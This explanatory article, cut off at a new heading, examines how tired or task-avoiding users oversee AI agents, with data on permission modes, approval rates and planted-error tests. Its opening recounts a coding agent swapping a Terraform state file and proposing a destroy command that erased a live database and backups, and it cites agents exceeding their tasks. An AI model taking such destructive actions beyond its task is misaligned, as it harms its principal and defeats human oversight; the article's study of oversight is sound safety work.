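# How tiredness and task avoidance affect the oversight of AI agents, and how to design safeguards that do not need an attentive user

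## The decisions a person makes when handing work to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step work by taking actions, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money. Its principal is the person it acts for, who can grant or withdraw its access. Programmers use agents to write and run software, and office workers use them to sort files, answer mail and fill in forms. Each time, the principal decides how much access to give the agent and how closely to check what it does. Psychologists and engineers have long studied how tired or bored people work alongside automation. Their research is relevant to whether people give agents more access, and check them less, when they are tired or would rather not do the job themselves.

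### A cleanup late in the evening

Alexey Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he began moving a website to Amazon's cloud at about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026, with the help of Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic. The agent used Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from a written description and lists what it has built in a "state file". Grigorev already used Terraform for the platform where his students submit their coursework. Claude Code advised a separate setup for the new site, but he combined the two to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

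Grigorev had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one. Without that record, Terraform started to build everything a second time. He noticed an implausibly long list of new resources, stopped the run, and told the agent to find the duplicates and delete them. Meanwhile, he fetched the old state file and pointed the agent to it. The agent replaced the current file with the old one without his noticing, then proposed to finish the job with a single command, "terraform destroy". This looked logical to him, so he let it run. But the state file now described the live course platform, so the command removed the database, which held two and a half years of submissions, along with the network around it and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that he could not see and restored it 24 hours later.

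Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* adds that he was running the agent in a mode that skips permission checks. He recalls in the interview that the agent called deleting the items one by one "boring", while in his own post the reason is that one command would be cleaner and simpler. He never says that he was tired. He blames over-reliance on the agent and overconfidence in his own Terraform skills, and either could have led to the same outcome had he been well rested. The case is therefore not evidence about tiredness, but it is useful because it contains three decisions that people tend to treat as one.

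One decision was granting, which means deciding what the agent may do and access. Grigorev let the agent work in an account that held the live platform and act there without asking for approval. Another was checking, which means examining an agent's plan, action or result before accepting it. He caught the long list of resources, but later saw the destroy command and did not stop it. The third was making the effort to set up safeguards. Before ten o'clock, he could already have set up deletion protection, backups that Terraform could not reach and a state file in shared storage. He added them the next day, while he waited for Amazon.

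A developer who is certainly tired could hand the same cleanup to an agent and choose how much access to give it. Under narrow access, the agent can touch only the new project and asks before each deletion. Under full access, it can touch the whole account and asks nothing. Full access spares her an hour of interruptions, so she may well choose it. She may also know that she is not at her best and read the final list of deletions twice. She might instead keep the narrow settings because changing them is a chore, then approve every request, or she might stop working. Her tiredness does not determine which of these she does, and we would learn little about her other decisions from a study that observed only one.

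The decisions also differ in when they require effort. A check takes a little effort each time and may be needed dozens of times in an evening, while a safeguard takes a lot of effort to set up and may never be needed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* notes that a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what the agent can touch, needs new configuration for each new capability, while switching off all permission prompts needs no upkeep. This makes the least protected option the easiest for a tired user to maintain.

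Permission is quick to grant and tends to stay in force. Claude Code shows a warning the first time a user starts it without permission checks, and once the user accepts, later sessions skip the warning. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that users could withdraw folder access from an existing session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, only by changing operating system settings or removing the app. Access that a user grants while tired can therefore still be in force after they have rested.

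### How an agent acts, and who approves

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as a software system that includes one or more AI models, operates in an environment and takes actions in it. The model only produces text. To act, it writes a request to use a tool, which is ordinary software that can, for example, read a file, run a command or send an email. The program around the model carries out the request and returns the result as text, which the model uses to write its next request. A job such as Grigorev's cleanup may take hundreds of these rounds. Permission systems operate after the model writes a request and before the program carries it out.

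Two separate controls apply there. One limits what the agent can reach, and the other determines when it must stop and ask. Feng and colleagues give the example of an agent that can use only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision. It can do very little, but it is highly independent. An agent that has many tools but keeps consulting its user is the reverse case. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, part of the manual for the company's programming agent Codex, also distinguishes the technical boundary around the agent from the policy on when it must ask before crossing that boundary. The permissions Grigorev granted were broad in both respects.

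Products differ in their names for the settings, but four arrangements cover most of what a principal will meet.

| Arrangement | Who decides whether an action runs | In Claude Code | In Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt per action | The user, at the moment of the request | Manual mode | "untrusted" policy, for commands outside a trusted set |
| Standing rule | The user, in advance, for a class of actions | Allow, ask and deny rules | Rules for commands with a given beginning |
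| Automated reviewer | A second model | Auto mode | Auto-review |
| Bypass mode | Nobody apart from the agent | bypassPermissions | Full access |

A permission prompt asks the user to approve or refuse one action before it runs. It usually shows the command and leaves the user to work out the effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. (The title refers to "YOLO mode", a common nickname for bypass mode.) Even an alert user who reads the whole prompt cannot tell from it what will happen to the files.

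Standing rules let a person decide in advance what an agent may do. They can be very good or very bad, depending on how much they cover. A rule that forbids the agent to delete a certain folder works without anyone's attention, and according to Anthropic's documentation, such deny rules apply in every mode of Claude Code, including bypass. A rule that allows every command beginning with "python" permits almost anything, because a Python program can do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one configuration file at OpenAI always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself in YOLO mode.

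With an automated reviewer, a separate model allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic has made this the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, and announced in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that most Claude apps would follow. A user too tired to change the settings used to get a stream of prompts, but now gets the automated reviewer and must take a deliberate step to reach bypass mode. Studies from when prompts were the default may therefore not predict what happens when users are tired now.

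Office tools use the same arrangements, sometimes less visibly. ChatGPT's chat mode required Michael and Roesner to approve every action that a permission covered, and they could not approve actions in advance. They could not set any permissions in its agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

The interfaces also combine granting access with checking actions. In Claude Code's Manual mode, a prompt can offer "Yes, and switch to auto mode" alongside a plain yes. Choosing it approves the current action and changes who judges all later ones, with a single keypress. According to Trębacz and colleagues, users frustrated by frequent approvals switch to full access, write overly permissive rules, or approve commands without fully understanding the consequences. The first two responses grant broad access, while in the third the access granted stays as narrow as before but the checking fails.

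### What "tired" can mean

Someone who says "I was too tired to look" may be describing any of several states, with different causes.

Sleep loss causes the most literal kind of tiredness. This tiredness depends on how long a person has been awake, how well they have slept recently and their body clock, regardless of what they have been doing. For example, an engineer woken by an alarm at 3 a.m. asks an agent to repair a server but can hardly focus on the commands it proposes.

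Mental fatigue is the tiredness and unwillingness to exert more effort that follow prolonged, demanding thought. At six in the evening, a lawyer who has been drafting contracts since the morning might have an agent send them out but be too tired to read its plan.

Passive fatigue comes from monotonous monitoring with little to do. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) treats it as a distinct way that drivers lose alertness, separate from fatigue caused by hard effort or lack of sleep. For example, a bookkeeper who has watched an agent match invoices for two hours, with nothing to correct, may no longer be paying attention when it pays the wrong supplier.

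Habituation is a weakening response to a repeated signal, and it can occur without tiredness. A well-rested developer might approve the thirtieth request to run the tests without noticing that this one also deletes a folder.

Avoidance depends more on the task than on the person's energy. A manager who dreads a backlog of complaints gives an agent the entire mailbox to avoid opening it. She may be fully alert, and may spend the time she saves on harder work that she likes better. But checking the agent's replies would mean reading the complaints she wanted to avoid.

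These causes call for different remedies. A break may help the lawyer but will do little for the engineer, who needs sleep. The bookkeeper might benefit from having more to do. Fewer or more varied prompts might help the developer, but none of these changes would address the manager's reason for handing over the mailbox. The common term "approval fatigue" obscures these differences because it refers to a decline in scrutiny as permission prompts accumulate, whatever the cause. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn designers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference, since it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep the work moving.

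Researchers have trouble separating these states even in the laboratory. Holgado, Sanabria and Place (2026), in *Do All Paths Lead to Mental Fatigue*, point out that studies commonly give people a long mental task, observe worse performance or higher ratings of fatigue, and conclude that the task caused mental fatigue. Boredom, sleepiness or low motivation could produce the same results, and participants asked only about fatigue cannot report that they were fed up. Their paper is an opinion piece about sport science, but the objection applies equally to a study of people approving an agent's commands. *A novel protocol to induce mental fatigue* recommends supplementing self-reports with evidence that the task was demanding, such as a decline in performance on it. This is a sensible minimum, but it would not exclude boredom, so a good study would measure that as well.

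### Two claims to test

The suspicion that tired people are careless with agents amounts to two claims:

1. Sleep loss, mental fatigue, passive fatigue, habituation and avoidance each raise the chance that a person makes a broad grant.
2. Each of them lowers the chance that a person makes a real check.

Tiredness and task avoidance could impair how people set an agent's permissions without impairing how they review its work, or the reverse. If only permission-setting suffers, a deployer can fix permissions in advance and still rely on people to review the results. If only review suffers, people choose sensible limits at any hour, but their approvals late in the day are unreliable. Each effect also needs separate testing for each mental state, since a finding about sleep-deprived people may not apply to bored ones.

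A permission grant is broad here if it gives the agent more access than the job requires, or lets it act without asking more often than the job requires. The best evidence that tired people make broader grants would be an experiment that randomly assigned people to be tired or rested, confirmed that the two groups differed in tiredness, and then offered everyone the same job with the same permission options. Participants should also be able to do the work themselves or leave it until the next day, because a tired person may prefer either. The claim would gain support if the tired group chose broad access more often, and lose support if that group chose equal or narrower access or tended to put the job off.

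Usage logs are weaker evidence. A rise in the use of bypass mode after 10 p.m. might only mean that people work on low-stakes hobby projects at night, or that the most experienced users work latest. A finding that tired people hand over more tasks would bear on the claim only indirectly, because they might hand over ten jobs instead of five and still keep the agent within one folder for all of them.

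The second claim depends on what counts as a real check. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a lapse in oversight as users staying involved but accepting the agent's output without sufficiently evaluating its substance. By that standard, clicking or scrolling through a summary is not a check. A real check examines something that would look different if the agent were wrong, and it happens while the person can still refuse or correct the work. For Grigorev's last command, that meant looking at the list of what Terraform was about to destroy.

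Approval rates don't show how carefully people review an agent's work. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts by Anthropic's count, but most prompts probably concern harmless commands, which a careful reader would also approve. People's own reports don't settle the question either, since a person can feel attentive while looking at the wrong thing. Researchers can get better evidence by planting errors and seeing whether reviewers catch them. The second claim would gain support if tired people opened the relevant file less often and missed more planted errors than rested people, and would lose support if they caught at least as many.

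An experiment that plants errors must also count refusals of harmless actions, because a person who refuses everything will catch every planted error without checking anything. A tired reviewer may also read the right file to the end and still miss the fault. That is a failure of ability, whereas the second claim is about whether people look at all. A reminder to look may help someone who has stopped looking, but it won't help someone who looks and cannot see the problem.

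## Measuring how much checking takes place

### What approval rates can show

Every product that asks for approval can log the answers, so the approval rate is the easiest measure of checking to collect. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission prompts in Claude Code. By August the rate had risen to 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

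They may well do so, but the number can't show it. Let *h* be the share of prompts that ask for something harmful, *c* the share of harmful prompts that a user refuses, and *f* the share of harmless prompts that she refuses anyway, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood the job. Then:

approval rate = 1 − [*h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*]

Suppose one prompt in a thousand is harmful. If two users refuse the same number of harmless prompts, but one catches every harmful prompt and the other catches none, their approval rates will differ by only a tenth of a percentage point. Both rates could round to 97%. The rise from 93% is just as hard to interpret, because users may have read less or the agent may have proposed fewer actions worth refusing.

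Users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But a plan is a guess at what the user wants, and there are many ordinary reasons to reject one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the ways agents ask for approval, and finds that plans and before-and-after views of a file give the most information, while prompts for single commands give the least. For both reasons, we would expect even fully alert users to reject plans more often than single commands. Rejecting a plan also doesn't mean that the user would have noticed a dangerous step in it.

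Some agent actions never reach a reviewer because users have approved them in advance. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that allowed some shell commands, and the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python or Node, which permits almost as much. About 62% had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These figures don't measure how carefully the same people read the prompts they still received, but the permissions do affect the approval rate, because a session in bypass mode produces no prompts to count.

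### One dangerous command among many safe ones

To measure checking, the experimenter has to know which prompts were bad. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was recording. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

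The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, slightly more than the 3% of prompts that Claude Code users refuse in ordinary work. Anthropic doesn't report how often testers refused the harmless prompts in the experiment, so some of their refusals of dangerous commands may have been luck.

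The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the files. Some may have recognised the danger and approved the command anyway because the environment was disposable. But people also tend to take more care when they know they are being evaluated. It is hard to say which effect was larger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of what a developer would catch on a live system.

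The decline within sessions is weaker evidence than the overall figure. Each tester met one dangerous command, so Anthropic could not compare the same person early and late. It also doesn't report randomizing the length of the sessions or the position of the dangerous command. Testers who approve quickly get through more prompts, so they would be over-represented among those who met the command late. Suppose four in five testers work slowly, refuse 20% of dangerous commands and never reach 50 prompts, while the rest approve quickly and refuse 5% throughout. The refusal rate would be 17% early and 5% late, although nobody's attention had changed.

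People do much better when they are looking for threats. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. The game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats. The average player caught two-thirds of them. Some players caught threats by refusing nearly everything. While 35.2% of players caught every threat, only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. Another 7% approved every prompt.

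The players, commands and stakes all differed from those in Anthropic's experiment, so we can't attribute the whole gap to how common the threats were. Still, we can't use the catch rate from a drill full of obvious attacks to predict how often people will catch a rare bad command during ordinary work.

Approvals can also fail when people have asked to see the requests. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote their own rules for an agent. Even so, 148 actions that exceeded the task ran, and participants had personally approved 133 of them.

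### When people check in other ways

A user who has stopped reading prompts may be watching the agent's work instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) supports this possibility with usage data from Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong.

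If that is right, a fall in attention to prompts overstates the fall in checking. The rise in interruptions only partly supports this, though. Users can correct the agent by refusing a prompt, but if they receive none they have to interrupt it, so interruptions could rise without any increase in vigilance. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, and notes that experienced users don't intervene much more often. The increase is about four turns in every hundred.

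Users also interrupt for different reasons. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions. In 32% of these, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, while in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they had enough help to carry on alone, or wanted to do the next step themselves. A count of interruptions therefore includes many that involved no check. Anthropic also says that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Claude Code's settings at the time pushed new users towards approving each action.

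Fewer interventions can be a good sign, because an agent that makes fewer mistakes needs less correction. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But an inattentive team would also intervene less, so a deployer cannot tell from a falling count alone whether the agent has improved or people have stopped checking.

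Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers oversee agents in at least four ways: they set limits beforehand, plan the work with the agent, watch it run and review the result. A developer may do three of these well and still approve every prompt without reading it. But some of these other forms of oversight are weaker than they look. Dhanorkar found developers treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct, which protects them only from faults the tests cover.

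Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said that they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them and 20.6% that they approve by default. Half (50.5%) said that they set limits in advance, 52.3% that they check the finished work and 40.2% that they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Most (76.6%) said that they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully. A third said that they had become less careful about requests over time.

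The interviews suggest several reasons for this. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, but the requests were very similar, and "after that, I stopped caring". Another described having three hours to deliver and said, "I'm not going to read anything." Others relaxed after the agent performed reliably several times, and one found careful reading exhausting.

These answers are volunteers' descriptions of themselves, and they are not very consistent. For example, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but far fewer said they read the requests carefully. Dissanayake and colleagues found a more basic problem in a preliminary study of 12 people who use AI in daily life. The participants could describe lapses in their oversight afterwards, but might not notice them at the time. Questionnaires can record what reviewers intend to do, but will miss lapses they never noticed.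 For their main study, the researchers therefore tracked the gaze, clicks and physiological signals of 36 participants as they worked with a programming agent whose output was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong without any outward sign.

Reports of damage don't depend on people noticing their own lapses, but they have other gaps. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gathers 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, mostly from the issue pages of software projects. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or flaws not yet shown to cause damage. The researchers coded 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label the full set, and reviewed its labels. They judged that user review contributed to 105 of the 290.

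In 80 of the 105 reports, the user had set the agent to run without asking, so there was no prompt to read. These reports are mainly evidence about how users grant permission. In 31 reports, some of them also among the 80, the prompt failed to show what the command would do to the files, so a careful reader might have approved it too. People don't publish reports about bad commands they refused, so we can't use the collection to estimate how often review works.

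### Four reasons why scrutiny might fall

If a deployer finds that people catch less as the prompts accumulate, the cause could be mental fatigue, habituation, trust learned from a long run of safe requests, or time pressure. All four produce the same downward curve. Surveys often combine them too. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes cut short or skip reading the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or information overload.

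The experiments proposed below would help tell them apart. In each, the experimenter plants the same dangerous commands late in a session and varies one condition at random.

| Explanation | What the experimenter varies | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Mental fatigue | A quiet rest, or equally long hard work of another kind | People catch more after the rest than after the work |
| Habituation | The appearance of some prompts, including harmless ones | People catch more when the prompt looks unfamiliar |
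| Learned trust | The rate of bad requests earlier in the session | People who have met fewer bad requests catch less |
| Time pressure | Whether the deadline still applies | People catch more as soon as the deadline goes, without resting |

A test for mental fatigue needs to compare rest with hard work, because a rest break also takes people away from the prompts, and a habituated response often recovers after a pause. Half the participants could rest for twenty minutes while the other half do difficult arithmetic, so that both groups get away from the prompts but only one rests. Equal recovery in both groups would point to habituation. If only the rested group recovered, fatigue would be the better explanation.

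To test for habituation, the experimenter needs to change the prompt in a way that carries no information about danger, and might move the buttons or show the command in a different place. Harmless prompts must change as often as dangerous ones, otherwise participants will learn that an odd-looking prompt means danger. A new design could also briefly rouse a tired person, so the best participants for separating habituation from tiredness would be people who have slept well and just started work, but who have seen hundreds of the old prompts on previous days.

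To test learned trust, the experimenter could make one request in ten bad for some participants and one in a hundred for others, then give everyone the same dangerous commands. Participants need to find out when they have approved something bad, because otherwise someone who misses every bad request will believe that the agent has behaved perfectly.

Unlike the other explanations, learned trust may be reasonable. If reading a prompt takes ten seconds and one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a reviewer who catches every harmful command spends nearly three hours reading for each one she stops. That is too long if the command would have overwritten a scratch file, but well worth it if the command would have erased a production database. The mistake is to carry the habit of trusting prompts from low-stakes work into high-stakes work. Better rest would not change this habit, but finding out about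 a single bad request might.

Time pressure is the easiest factor to vary, but also the easiest to confuse with the others. In the game that Wauters analysed, players missed more threats near the end of a round. They had seen more prompts by then, but as Wauters points out, they were also running out of time. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could tell half of the participants after 60 prompts that the deadline no longer applies, then compare the two groups on the next 20 prompts. Everyone should see the same number of prompts at the same point in the session, so that the people without a deadline don't also get a rest.

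Several of these causes may operate at once. A developer may be tired, have a release due in an hour and have watched the agent behave well all week. Separating their effects would take many participants, because each should see very few planted commands. If each participant sees one dangerous command, an experiment needs roughly 100 people per group to have the usual 80% chance of distinguishing a catch rate of 17% from one of 5%.

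### How to measure checking in a deployment

A team can measure how much its reviewers catch without knowing why they miss the rest. It should first count how many consequential actions reach a reviewer and how many run under a standing rule or in bypass mode. If 40% of harmful actions would produce a prompt, and reviewers catch half of those, prompts stop only 20% of harmful actions. Training the reviewers would raise the catch rate but wouldn't affect the 60% they never see.

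The next step is to plant errors at random times. For permission prompts, the team can do as the vendor did in Anthropic's experiment and change only the displayed text, so that approval runs a harmless command. The errors should resemble what could go wrong in the team's own work, such as a deletion outside the project folder or a payment to an account that isn't on the invoice. Reviewers should know in advance that there will be tests, but not when, and should hear the result afterwards. Knowing about the tests will probably make them more careful, so the team should treat the catch rate as an upper limit.

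A test that uses swapped prompt text is unfair to people who check later. Someone who lets the agent run and then reads every changed file will approve the swapped prompt and find nothing wrong, because the swap did not affect the files. The team should therefore also plant faults in finished work, inside a copy of the project where they can do no harm, and record whether anyone finds them before the work would have gone out. Security teams have had a similar problem with fake phishing emails. *Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, 2026) reports on an analysis of 2.47 million simulated attacks, which recommends counting leaked passwords and reports to the security team as well as clicks. The equivalent for agents is to record who approved the fault, who corrected it later and who told a colleague.

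Each planted error needs some harmless requests for comparison. A reviewer who refuses 60% of planted errors and 2% of harmless requests is telling them apart, but one who refuses 60% and 55% barely is. The first rate minus the second is a usable score. The errors must also stay rare, or the test will resemble the browser game. Ten reviewers who each receive one planted error a week will produce 130 results in a quarter. That is enough to estimate the team's catch rate to within about nine percentage points, but not to rank individuals, who will have received only 13 each.

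Some tasks have more than one defensible answer, so there is no planted error to find. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts work through a data problem with an AI agent that was randomly assigned to favour one of two reasonable options at each choice. The analysts chose the agent's option in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the roughly 50% expected from independent judgement. Only 15% mentioned the agent when explaining their choices. Following a well-argued suggestion isn't necessarily a failure to check, but a team that finds agreement this high should not count its analysts as an independent second opinion.

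Measuring review time is easier than planting errors, and it is most useful when compared with the complexity of what the person reviewed. People read at roughly four words a second, so a 60-word script takes about 15 seconds. Someone who approves it in two seconds has not read it. The team can plot the typical review time against the length of the command or the number of changed lines. If people are reading, the time should rise with length. A flat line at two seconds is a warning that they are not. Experts may recognise a familiar command at a glance, so it helps to leave out routine ones. A long review time is weak evidence of reading, since the user may have been away from the screen. Logging whether the reviewer opened the changed file makes the measure more informative.

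Finally, the team should sort refusals by hour of the day and by the number of prompts the person has seen in the session. The two usually rise together, so the team needs cases where only one is high, such as the fifth prompt at six in the evening or the eightieth at ten in the morning. If people miss more after many prompts even in the morning, habituation or learned trust is a likelier cause than a long day. Misses among the first few prompts of an evening session suggest tiredness or a deadline.

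Refusals of real requests can mislead here, because people may save routine jobs for the evening and so have less to refuse. Planted errors avoid that problem if the team spreads them evenly over the day and over each session. The team should also compare each reviewer's results with their own at other times, since people who work late may differ from those who don't. Splitting a quarter's 130 results by early or late hours and by few or many prompts leaves about 32 in each of the four groups, so a gap of 20 percentage points between two groups could still be chance.

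## Predicting what tiredness does to judgement

A team that compares its reviewers' catch rates early and late in the day needs some idea of how large a difference to look for. Psychologists have argued for nearly three decades about how much worse people perform after hard mental work, and their estimates range from almost no effect to a moderate one. Differences in how long the hard work lasted may explain much of that range.

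### Running out of self-control, or finding effort more costly

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next, even if the tasks are unrelated. They called this "ego depletion". *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues, 2021) defines self-control broadly enough to include overriding any habitual response, such as clicking "yes". On this theory, a lawyer who has spent an hour staying patient with a difficult client should then be worse at reading an agent's plan.

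In the rival account, people weigh the effort of a task against what they expect to gain from it, and fatigue makes them more averse to the effort rather than using up a mental resource. Yang and Holroyd (2026) point out in *Temporal dynamics of effort discounting* that mental effort is usually unpleasant even for rested people. A tired lawyer could still read the plan, but reading it seems less worthwhile.

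These accounts differ on what happens when the stakes rise. Telling the lawyer that the agent is about to email every client should help if she is only reluctant, but won't if she has run out of self-control. Baumeister's own results count against the simple version of his theory. In *The Triumph of Ego Depletion*, he recalls that depleted participants performed well when he offered them a good incentive, although they were even more depleted afterwards. He concluded that people conserve their energy before it runs out. This revised theory is hard to tell apart from the effort-cost account, since both hold that tired people could do more than they choose to. The main practical difference is that Baumeister expects extra effort to leave people more depleted, so a reviewer who makes an extra effort on one alarming command may be less careful with the ones after it.

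Researchers have tested the effort-cost account most directly with physical work. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice*, Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2020) asked people to choose between options involving physical effort, before and after tiring exertion, and found that exertion raised the subjective cost of further effort. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of momentary fatigue and persistence in effort-based choice*, Müller, Klein-Flügge and colleagues (2021) found that fatigue rises and falls from moment to moment, and that people become less willing to work for a reward as their fatigue rises.

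The evidence on mental effort is thinner. *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* noted in 2018 that researchers had found this reluctance after sleep loss and physical exertion, but had not yet shown it after mental work. *Fatigue Symptoms Influence Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* reports that people with more fatigue were less willing to choose mentally demanding options, though they didn't seem to care less about the reward. But that study compared people who already differed in fatigue, some of whom had depression, so it can't show that becoming tired causes the reluctance.

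### What the large replications found

Psychologists usually give the size of such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. If scores follow a bell curve, we can use *d* to calculate how often a randomly chosen tired person would do worse than a randomly chosen rested one. This happens 50% of the time when *d* is 0, 52% when it is 0.06, and 59% when it is 0.33.

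The early literature suggested a larger effect than any of these. A 2010 meta-analysis put it at *d* = 0.62, which means a depleted person would do worse than a rested one about 67% of the time. But *Cognitive Reserve?* reports that the effect vanished when other researchers reanalysed the meta-analysis's 198 comparisons and corrected for publication bias, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than negative ones. Baumeister replies that if the positive findings were luck, there should be as many lucky findings in the opposite direction. That assumes authors and journals treated both kinds alike. A result showing that people do better when depleted would have looked like a failed experiment and might well have gone unpublished.

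Experiments that many laboratories run to a common plan avoid this problem, because the organisers publish the combined result whatever it is. The first such test of ego depletion, in 2016, covered 23 laboratories and found an effect of *d* = 0.04, with a margin of error that included zero, according to Discover Magazine. *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021) found a small but statistically significant effect of 0.10 among 1,775 people in 12 laboratories.

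Vohs and colleagues tried to test the theory more fairly by asking specialists in ego depletion to propose the tasks. Their 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people. In 20 laboratories, participants crossed out every letter "e" on a page, then either carried on or switched to a more complicated rule about neighbouring vowels. The researchers then timed how long participants persisted with tracing puzzles, most of which were impossible. In the other 16 laboratories, participants wrote a story for five minutes, and half of them had to avoid words containing "a" or "n". They then answered questions that call for a careful guess, such as how many seeds there are in a watermelon.

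The combined effect was *d* = 0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.14). The researchers had excluded 30% of participants under rules set in advance, far more than they expected, but including everyone raised the effect only to 0.08. The clearest difference was that people who had followed the fussy rule gave up on the puzzles about 27 seconds sooner, after an average of more than 16 minutes.

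In *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (2025), Dang, Xiao and colleagues made people work for much longer. Participants spent 30 to 40 minutes on an antisaccade task, which requires looking away from a cue that suddenly appears. They then did a go/no-go task, pressing a key for some signals and holding back for others. Across 14 samples and 2,078 people, the effect was *d* = 0.31 to 0.35, with almost no variation between samples.

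### Why longer work may matter

The tasks that Vohs and colleagues used barely tired people. On a seven-point scale, those who had done the demanding version rated their fatigue at 3.3 on average, against 2.9 for the others. Baumeister's complaint that most failed replications did not produce the depleted state is therefore reasonable, but it could be used to explain away any negative result. For a fair test, researchers have to measure fatigue separately and decide beforehand how much of it counts as depletion.

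Difficulty alone doesn't seem to be enough. Participants found writing without "a" and "n" much harder than writing normally, yet their later guesses were no worse (*d* = 0.01). Time spent is a more likely cause. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* reports that about 45 minutes of self-control made people in two samples more inclined to choose fighting later, and suggests that many earlier studies failed to find an effect because their tasks were short. Still, the study by Dang and colleagues also used different tasks from the earlier ones, and both of its tasks involve holding back a response. Randomly assigning people to 5, 15 or 40 minutes of the same work would show whether duration makes the difference.

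Vohs and colleagues did find a larger effect among participants who said the first task had tired them more. This fits the same explanation, but they asked about fatigue after the second task, so someone who had just given up on a puzzle might have blamed tiredness.

Baumeister considers the matter settled. *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024), a review defending his position, describes the effect's replicability as "well established" and attributes this to better methods, especially longer and stronger manipulations. It also says that alternative explanations have largely failed. He has since called the experiment by Dang and colleagues a complete success for the theory.

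The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, a long-standing critic, accepts the new result but not the conclusion. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he argues that an effect that appears only after half an hour or more of intense work is ordinary mental fatigue, which researchers have studied for over a century. Under the original theory, a few minutes of self-control, such as resisting a biscuit, were enough to cause the effect. More than a thousand studies have tested ego depletion, most of them with brief tasks, and he thinks their findings need to be retested from scratch.

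Inzlicht has the stronger argument about the older studies, but the two men now agree that long, hard work affects what people do next. That effect is what matters to someone deploying an agent, and it can be real even if neither the store nor the reluctance is the right explanation.

Nobody in these experiments was checking an agent's work, so any conversion to catch rates is rough. If rested reviewers catch half of all planted errors, and a long session lowers their performance by a third of a standard deviation, they would then catch about 37%. That loss is worth preventing, but a team could easily miss it. With the 130 planted errors per quarter described earlier, split evenly between tired and rested reviewers, a real gap of this size would produce a statistically significant result only about a third of the time.

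### The judges and the nurses

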